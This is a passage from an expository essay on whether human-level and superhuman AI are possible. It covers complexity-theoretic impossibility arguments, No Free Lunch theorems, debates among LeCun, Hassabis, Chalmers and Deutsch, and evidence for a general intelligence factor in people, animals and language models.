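4. If a perfect small program exists, her method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it finds can do so.
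5. Her method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so she cannot have such a method.

The last step relies on a result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which shows that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Because Hirahara's proof uses algorithms that make random choices, the theorem about AI needs the assumption that no fast algorithm, even with the help of random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption implies that NP differs from P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can quickly solve. Most computer scientists think that P and NP differ, but nobody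 has proved it.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The algorithms of October 2026 solve 3-SAT, a famous NP problem, faster than many experts had thought possible. The problem is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least about 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε greater than zero, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to n.

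In the new algorithms, the exponent grows in proportion to n log log n/√(log n), which is a shrinking fraction of n as n increases. This refutes the hypothesis. But the exponent eventually exceeds n raised to any power below 1, such as n^0.99, so the running time is still far beyond polynomial. P versus NP remains open, and the assumption behind the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues has not been refuted.

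The refutation also does little to make hard problems easier in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond their assumption when they say that learning behaviour in situations of real-world complexity would take astronomical resources. NP-hardness alone does not imply this, since an algorithm could be slower than every polynomial and still much faster than 2ⁿ. Researchers usually supported such stronger claims with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows the new algorithms but rules out much faster ones. They show that many results based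 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the replacement, with only slightly weaker limits. A supporter of the theorem could therefore still support the claim about resources with a plausible but unproven hypothesis.

### Whose behaviour does the theorem cover?

A more basic problem with the theorem is that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for two things, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. When they introduce the learning problem, the symbol stands for data from human behaviour, but in the proof it can stand for data from any distribution, including those that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those artificial cases, and step 2 of the proof gives no reason to expect it to succeed on them.

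Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of the game, for instance, and the scenes they react to contain edges, surfaces and objects. Learning methods can exploit such structure because they have an "inductive bias", a tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks that recognise photographs work well partly because their design suits natural images. If the theorem covers only methods that can learn from any distribution, it amounts to the familiar fact that no fast method can learn everything.

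Guerzhoy also shows that if we replace "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, the same reasoning would make that task intractable too, even though neural networks learned it in 2012. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the theorem as an example of how formalising an argument can expose a flaw. To repair the proof, its defenders would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and give a reason to think that the particular structure of that behaviour makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible.

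Even a repaired theorem would not rule out superhuman machines, because it concerns machines that resemble people. A machine can surpass people at chess by making moves no person would make, and programs have learned to beat people by playing against themselves, without records of human games. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly want to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They accept that human cognition could in principle be realised as computation, but predict that systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail under rigorous testing. That prediction is about engineering, and most of the support for it comes from the disputed theorem.

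### Skill and background understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), long before machines could learn much from data. AI researchers mostly wrote explicit rules and facts into their programs. Dreyfus thought this was bound to fail because people do not rely on such rules to act intelligently. A learner driver may need a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and often cannot say how.

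People also rely on an enormous background of everyday understanding. In one story that AI researchers used, a girl wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Her friend warns that Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back". Readers know at once that "it" means the new kite, because they know about presents, shops and unwanted duplicates. A programmer could write down these facts, but the program would then need rules for deciding which facts matter in each situation, and more rules for applying those rules. Dreyfus drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that this background is mostly a practical familiarity with the world, which nobody could turn into a list of facts.

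Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right about rule-based AI, and its history largely supports that view. But machines do not have to follow written rules. A neural network can learn from examples, much as an experienced driver does. Dreyfus considered neural networks in later work, but expected them to generalise as people do only if they shared our needs and feelings and had bodies something like ours. Language models now understand stories like the one about Jack without having bodies. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so this kind of understanding may still depend on human bodily experience, but the machine does not seem to need such experience of its own.

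In 2020, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument that computers will not have human-like intelligence because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. This is more plausible for bodily skills and for knowledge that people rarely write down. But engineers can put a computer in a robot and let it learn among people for years. Turing suggested in 1950 that researchers might build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, instead of imitating an adult mind.

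### New uses for old things

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that algorithms cannot discover new uses for things, as all organisms can. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as a weapon. Nobody could list all its possible uses, or deduce one from another. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. A person might notice that the block's sharp corners could crack a shell. They think the robot could do this only if its programmers had already supplied the relevant properties and ways of combining them, because an algorithm cannot go beyond the possibilities built into it. They argue that organisms can discover new uses because organisms maintain themselves and so have goals of their own.

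The weak point is the inference that because nobody can list the uses, no algorithm can find them. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a limited vocabulary and grammar can produce endless new ones. A robot that could represent shapes, weights and forces in general could discover that a heavy object with corners cracks shells, even if nobody had thought of that use. It could also learn this by accidentally dropping the engine block on a coconut.

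Machines have already made discoveries of this kind. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the most successful, to try to produce an electronic circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits generated no signal of its own but worked as a radio, using the wiring of its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had not listed "aerial" among the possible uses of the wiring. They had chosen the goal themselves, so the example does not show that a machine can have goals of its own, but it does show that a machine can find a new use for something while pursuing a goal it was given.

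### Evolution and childhood

Natural processes produce general intelligence, and all these arguments must be consistent with that fact. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and parents raise children without one. This counts heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could build such a system without a predictive model of it. Engineers also often build systems without such a model. Nobody can predict in detail what a large language model will output, and its developers made it by setting up a learning process whose results they could not foresee.

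Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution worked with living matter, and that a computer program is not alive. This might save the claim that no computer could be as intelligent as a person, but to save their broader claim about machines, they would also have to rule out artificial systems made of living cells. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution's success does not contradict their theorem because evolution never had to imitate a given pattern of behaviour, but engineers who want a capable machine do not have to imitate one either.

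Children show that a single physical system can acquire language, practical skill and an understanding of its surroundings within a few years. But they inherit brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which gives them a very useful inductive bias. Engineers have to find a starting point that works as well, and evolution's success does not guarantee that they will, because it may have depended on extraordinary luck. Still, evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it, so any argument implying that no physical process could do so is unsound.

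## How general are human minds, and is there room above them?

Evolution produced human-level intelligence, but we cannot infer from this how general that intelligence is or whether anything could surpass it. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether people have general intelligence at all. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His reason, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), was that we are general across the problems we can imagine, but there are many we cannot imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun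 calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He calls a system general if its design would in theory let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that both brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) meet this standard, because they are approximately Turing machines. LeCun had cited chess as a task at which people are terrible. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and jumbo jets, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

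### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun set out his side more fully in a February 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They discuss two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can learn to specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because anyone who gives them is defining generality by what humans can do and then concluding that humans are general.

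They answer the first reason by pointing out that an educated adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven. They answer the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet computers play much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution adapted us to the tasks that mattered for survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for computers. Other animals have skills that we lack, such as navigating by echoes.

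They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a real person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We don't notice the rest because we cannot see our own blind spots.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak because a machine can run any program without being generally intelligent. A 1980s games console with enough extra memory could do so, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because someone else would have to write the programs. His examples of science and aircraft are better evidence because they show that people can find solutions to many kinds of problem their ancestors never faced. Fast Company reports that many researchers also disagree with LeCun, saying that people don't have to be the best at everything, or beat a calculator at arithmetic, to be generalists.

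Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun also says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. So he and Hassabis disagree mostly about what "general" means, not about whether machines could match or surpass people.

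### No free lunch

LeCun's mathematical argument relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and extended to search with William Macready in 1997. In the version for learning, every method predicts unseen cases equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

A small example shows why. A forecaster sees the weather on two days and has to predict the third. Each day is either sunny (S) or wet (W), so there are eight possible sequences. One rule, "same", predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another, "change", predicts that it will be different.

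| Three days | "Same" | "Change" |
|---|---|---|
| S S S | right | wrong |
| S S W | wrong | right |
| S W S | wrong | right |
| S W W | right | wrong |
| W S S | right | wrong |
| W S W | wrong | right |
| W W S | wrong | right |
| W W W | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and no other rule could do better. Any first two days can be followed by sun or rain, so any prediction for the third day is right in exactly one of the two possible sequences.

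Now suppose that each day's weather has a 75 per cent chance of being the same as the day before. "Same" is then right 75 per cent of the time and "change" only 25 per cent. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the case where all eight sequences count equally.

The world we live in is much more like the second case. If all possible problems were equally likely, almost all data would be patternless noise. One way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Most strings of binary digits have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten digits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets, however, are highly compressible, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out. The same paper finds that neural networks,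 even untrained language models, are biased towards simple patterns. In networks designed for images, this bias is also relevant to quite different data, such as tables. One learner can therefore do well at many kinds of real problem, though it will do badly on problems with no pattern to find.

LeCun concludes from the theorems that a completely general intelligence is impossible. He is right if "completely general" means good at every possible problem. But the theorems apply to people as much as to machines, and they don't show which does better on the problems that actually arise.

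### Jacks of all trades

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorems depend on counting every possible problem. On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, he proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", under which getting better at some problems generally means getting worse at others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but evolution could never produce it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that excels at everything. He also thinks specialists would outcompete any generalist.

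Kevin Kelly, writing on The Technium, compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things fairly well but none very well. Goldfeder and colleagues add the machine learning example of negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because both need the same limited capacity. They doubt that a single AI for folding both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialized one.

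These are good reasons to expect specialists to beat generalists with the same resources, but machines can have far more resources than people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, over five million times as much. A machine could also surpass people by beating the best humans at each task, even if specialised machines still beat it. A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that, despite the theorems, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a point at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be a long way from it.

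A single system can also contain specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that a general system might match a protein-folding program if it sent each task to a suitable part of itself, and some AI models already work roughly this way. Hoel later added a note to his 2017 essay saying that individual AI agents can now do well across multiple tasks. He now expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

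Chess gives an idea of how much room there can be above the best human. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the strongest programs are rated about 3600. In the usual rating system, a player 718 points behind should score about 1.6 points in 100 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The comparison is rough because the programs earned their ratings mainly against one another. LeCun attributes people's weakness at chess to the structure of the brain, which is too slow and has too little memory to search through many lines of play, and no amount of practice would let a person search millions of positions a second.

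### Neurons and electronics

Similar physical differences may matter well beyond chess. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the hardware of brains and computers and finds very large gaps. The table uses round figures.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Operating speed | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs through at least 2 billion cycles a second |
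| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, the speed of light |
| Size | About 1.4 litres, the space inside a skull | A warehouse or more |
| Working memory | About four or five items at once | Billions of items |

A processor operates ten million times as fast as a neuron, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals. Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts have to work closely together. If a signal has to cross the system and return within a hundredth of a second, the system can be at most 60 centimetres across using nerve signals, or 1,500 kilometres across using light. Bostrom therefore estimates that an electronic mind could be as big as a dwarf planet and still be as closely connected as a brain less than a metre across.

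That doesn't mean a computer could think ten million times as fast as a person, because a neuron does much more each time it fires than a processor's switch does in one cycle, and billions of neurons work at once. Matching a brain may therefore take 10¹³ operations a second or far more. Computers have the clearest advantage in tasks that require many steps in a row. In half a second, a chain of neurons can complete about 100 steps, while a processor can complete a billion.

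Long-term memory is harder to compare. One estimate, based on how quickly people learn and forget, is that a person remembers only about a billion bits. Estimates based on counting synapses are millions of times higher. Whatever the right figure is, engineers can add memory to a computer and copy its contents exactly, which they cannot do with a brain.

The comparison shows that human brains are far from the physical limits on speed, size and working memory. It does not show that a bigger or faster machine would think better, because that depends on the software.

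### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. An emulated scholar running a million times as fast as a person could do nearly a thousand years of thinking in an eight-hour day. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual across many general fields. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded groups such as the scientific community, but his definition of collective superintelligence would include a group if it were far more capable than any organisation today. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

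These forms are good at different things. A large group works well when members can solve parts of a problem separately, as in checking thousands of possible drugs. It helps less when one mind has to hold the whole problem together, as in writing a great novel. Extra speed helps with anything a person could eventually do but may not help with things a person could never do. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. It probably wouldn't, which is a reason to treat quality as separate from speed.

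Chalmers, by contrast, holds that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence. The emulated scholar would therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's standard but have only human-level intelligence by Chalmers's, even after doing a thousand years' work in a day.

Intelligence can reasonably be defined to include speed or to exclude it, but the choice affects how much an argument for superhuman machines has to prove. If speed counts, emulating a human mind on fast enough hardware would be enough to surpass human intelligence. Otherwise, the argument also has to show that minds can be better than ours in some other way. If general intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, speed has to count for goals with deadlines. For example, a driver has to work out how to avoid a crash before it happens. For a goal with no deadline, such as proving a theorem, a slow mind may do as well as a fast one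 if it lives long enough to finish.

### From human level to beyond

Chalmers argues for greater intelligence, and not only greater speed, with what we can call the extension argument:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
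4. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will soon lead to AI+.

An "extendible" method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from that definition, so the argument depends on step 1.

Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce geniuses. Emulation is not extendible either. A more accurate emulation is closer to the original brain, and once it matches that brain, more accuracy adds nothing. The emulation argument, Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI, therefore doesn't by itself show that machines could surpass human intelligence.

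He thinks emulation would still help people find a method that does. Researchers could run emulations on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. He expects other methods to be extendible from the start. Programmers can improve almost any program they have written, and researchers can give a learning system a better learning method or more training.

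The case is weaker for machines that learn by imitating people, because perfect imitation has the same limit as perfect emulation. But Goldfeder and colleagues mention practice against oneself, evolutionary search and exploration in simulations as ways for a system to surpass human performance without copying it. These work best when the system can tell whether it has succeeded, as it can in a game or a computer-checked proof. It is less obvious how a machine could use them to become wiser than any person, because nobody has a reliable way to score wisdom.

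Chalmers considers two other ways to resist step 1. Humans might already be as intelligent as anything can be, or they might be at a local maximum, where any small change would make them less intelligent even though more intelligent minds are possible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit. He also thinks a local maximum is unlikely, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and at least one small change would probably be an improvement. Even if none were, designers could jump to a quite different kind of mind, whereas evolution has to proceed by small steps.

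### A ceiling near us?

Kelly doubts that there is much room above us, and this doubt does not depend on his view that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He argues that, as far as scientists know, no physical quantity is infinite, so each dimension of intelligence probably has a limit. People usually imagine that limit far above us, as we are above ants, but Kelly asks what evidence there is that "the limit is not us" and suggests that it may be only slightly beyond us. He expects future machines to be "extra-human", with many new kinds of thinking, but not necessarily above us.

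Some tasks support Kelly's view. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever beat such a player. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, even an excellent forecaster probably could not predict the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. Kelly also stresses that thinking is only part of solving a problem. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking hard about it, because the answer requires experiments, and cells take time to grow. If missing data or slow experiments limit most important tasks, a far better thinker might achieve only a little more than we do.

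But a limit can be far above the human level. Hoel's reader gives the example of speed, where machines can travel vastly faster than people without coming close to the speed of light. The limits in chess, arithmetic and memory also turned out to be well above the best human. A better thinker would get more from the same data and choose more useful experiments, even if it could not make cells grow faster.

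Human history is another reason to doubt that our intelligence is the highest possible. People built a technological civilisation soon after their ancestors became clever enough to do so, compared with the time evolution takes to change a brain. Bostrom infers that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have managed it. This makes it unlikely that evolution stopped at our level because nothing better was possible, though we can't infer from it how far above us the limit is. An artificial brain would not have to fit through a birth canal or run on the energy from a few meals a day, as a human brain does.

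### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that machines could exceed us, but only in speed and memory. He thinks people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being could understand.

The first part, about hardware, is that a brain can run any program given enough time and memory. In principle, then, we can compute anything a machine can, and people could use whatever technology makes the machine faster to make themselves faster too. The second part, about ideas, responds to scientists such as the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspect that we might be unable to grasp certain truths, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that a special part of a brain for grasping such truths would still be a kind of computer, so if someone lacked it, an artificial device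 that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

Patel doubts that everyone could explain everything the cleverest people can. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, the difference lies in what people have learned and want to learn. He says a friend of his will never speak Mandarin because he doesn't want to enough, not because his brain can't do it. Patel then points out that identical twins have very similar IQ scores even when they grow up in different families. Deutsch suggests that some trait nobody has measured might make parents treat such twins alike. Patel thinks differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

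Even if Patel is right about the twins, Deutsch's main claim could still be true, because the differences between brains might affect only speed and memory. But those differences could matter a lot. If a theory would take someone 500 years to understand, being able to understand it in principle makes little practical difference. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection in terms of computers. One universal computer can be far more capable than another, because real machines have limited memory and speed.

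Running a program is also different from understanding it. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second. A person with a pencil, taking a minute per position, would need 19 years without sleeping to do one second of the program's work. The person would then make an excellent move, but might understand the reasons for it no better than Searle understood Chinese in his room. The hardware argument shows that we could carry out any computation, but Deutsch needs the stronger claim that we could understand any explanation.

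Deutsch thinks that, with intricate changes to its neurons, an ape's brain could probably run a human mind. If so, apes and people differ mainly in their software, and machines with still better software might differ from us as we differ from apes. Deutsch would answer that there is nothing beyond universality, since a mind that can already explain everything has no further kind of explanation to reach. This is coherent, but it assumes that human software is already universal. The success of science so far is some evidence for that, but it cannot show that there are no truths we are unable to grasp, since we might not notice them.

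Deutsch's view leaves plenty of room for superhuman machines. Extra speed and memory produce better chess moves, and could also produce better designs and proofs. Deutsch can reply that people would keep up by adding the same hardware to their brains. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and Chalmers expects a biological core to limit the speed, and perhaps the thinking, of any enhanced brain that keeps one. Even if people did keep up by using electronic brain implants, they would count, by Chalmers's definitions, as artificial intelligence surpassing human intelligence.

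In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch argues that the possibility of AGI follows from the existence of universal computers. More recently, he responded to a test suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model, GPT-8, would solve the problem of quantum gravity and explain how it had done so. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply that we recognise people as general intelligences by their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning a given motivation into actions. On this view, a system that only answers prompts is not a general intelligence, however good its answers are. This is a stricter standard than the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, and it matters in science, where choosing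 a good problem is often a large part of the work. But a machine that never chose its own problems could still be better than any person at solving the ones it was given.

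## Is intelligence one ability or many?

When Patel cited the IQ scores of identical twins, he relied on a number that sums up many abilities. The case for using such a number, and for ranking minds on a single scale, rests largely on the g factor. Researchers have also looked for a similar factor in other animals, with mixed results, and in language models, with mostly strong results. But all this evidence concerns differences within a population, so it may be no guide to how people differ from machines.

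### How to extract a factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Positive correlations range from just above 0, where two sets of scores show almost no tendency to rise and fall together, to 1, where they do so exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests.

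Spearman proposed that one quantity, g, contributes to every test, along with something specific to each. Suppose a group of people take three tests and their scores have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **Puzzles** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

A test's "loading" is its correlation with g. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Writing v, a and p for the three loadings gives:

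- v × a = 0.60
- v × p = 0.50
- a × p = 0.40

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.75, so v is about 0.87. The same method gives about 0.69 for a and 0.58 for p. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance, or spread of scores, that g accounts for. Here the shares are 75, 48 and 33 per cent, which average 52 per cent.

Three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution, so this good fit is no evidence that g exists. Six tests would have 15 correlations but only six loadings, so a single factor could fail to fit. In practice, researchers find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, then check whether the correlations left unexplained are large enough to require more factors.

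Many studies of machines use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. In the example, the first component captures 67 per cent, more than the factor's 52 per cent, because it includes some variance that belongs to only one test. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first component captures at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Three tests with an average correlation of 0.5 therefore give at least 67 per cent, but twelve such tests might give only 54 per cent. Even three unrelated tests would give 33 per cent.

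*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. The result does not depend much on who wrote the tests, since g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. These scores also help predict how people do at school and at work. But the first component typically leaves another 40 to 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, and two people with the same g can have very different strengths.

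### The abilities below g

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which some researchers now use to define AGI, organises human abilities into a hierarchy, with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists identify the broad abilities much as they identify g, from correlations between tests. Some tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict, which suggests that they share a broad ability as well. The table lists six of the broad abilities.

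| Broad ability | A typical test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and supply the missing one |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Explain what words mean |
| Visual processing | Decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles |
| Short-term memory | Repeat a list of digits |
| Processing speed | Compare two shapes that appear only for an instant |
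| Quantitative knowledge | Do arithmetic |

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected g as a summary of the mind. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he argued that people have seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and prodigies who excel in a single field.

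In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Howard Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding others all had substantial loadings on one general factor. Loadings were generally lower for bodily skill and for some of the tests of music and self-understanding. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied too heavily on language and logic. This reliance might explain some of the correlations. But his theory would be much stronger with a set of tests on which the intelligences were independent, and its supporters have not produced one.

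The evidence from brain injuries is compatible with g. Injuries show that abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, but they don't show whether people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Similarly, a car's brakes can fail while its engine still runs, even though cars with better engines tend to have better brakes. Gardner's claim of near-independence therefore looks wrong for most of his intelligences. Pluralism about intelligence is still tenable, because g leaves about half the variance in people's scores unexplained.

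### Correlations without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as "mental energy", and later psychologists have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but it could arise in at least three ways without such a capacity.

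In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a way that test scores could correlate without a single general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share 25 processes on average. If a test score is just the sum of the processes it uses, the average correlation between tests will be 25/50, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find. Every test will then load on the general factor, g, although no single process contributes to all of them.

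Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow, a theory called mutualism. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a child who knows more words gets more out of lessons in reasoning. According to process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, each test requires some specialised processes and some general ones, such as those that control attention. Someone who is easily distracted may do badly on both vocabulary and puzzles, however good their specialised processes are. Different tests require different mixtures of the general processes, so g is a summary of their combined effects.

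All these theories predict positive correlations, so we can't use the correlations to tell which is right. If g is something like the efficiency of neurons, engineers might hope to find its equivalent in machines and increase it. If Thomson was right, there is no single property to increase, and they would have to improve many processes separately. That could be slower, but it would not stop them from building a machine that beats people on every test.

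### Mice, birds and monkeys

The evidence for g is weaker in other animals. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which is above zero but less than half the human average.

Individual studies often seem more impressive. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites experiments on mice in which the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance across five learning tasks. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for animal research as a whole. These figures are similar to the human ones, but most animal studies use few tasks, so the first factor can account for a substantial share of the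 variance even when the correlations are weak. By the formula above, five unrelated tasks give at least 20 per cent, and five tasks with Poirier's average correlation of 0.185 give at least 35 per cent.

The choice of tasks also matters. If every task in a study requires an animal to learn which signal leads to food, a good learner will do well on all of them, which may show only that the tasks are alike. Not all species fit the pattern, either. In song sparrows, researchers needed two factors to account for performance, and some tasks did not load on the first.

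*General Intelligence in Another Primate* points out that scores on different tasks correlate across primate species, but that it is unclear whether the causes are the same as those behind g among individual humans. One species might do better than another on several tasks because it has nimbler hands, for instance, even if hands don't explain why some members of that species do better than others. The study therefore looked for g among individual cotton-top tamarins. The same problem is more severe for anyone who wants to put people and machines on one scale.

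### A general factor in language models

To look for g in language models, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions, as a mental test. Early results differed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

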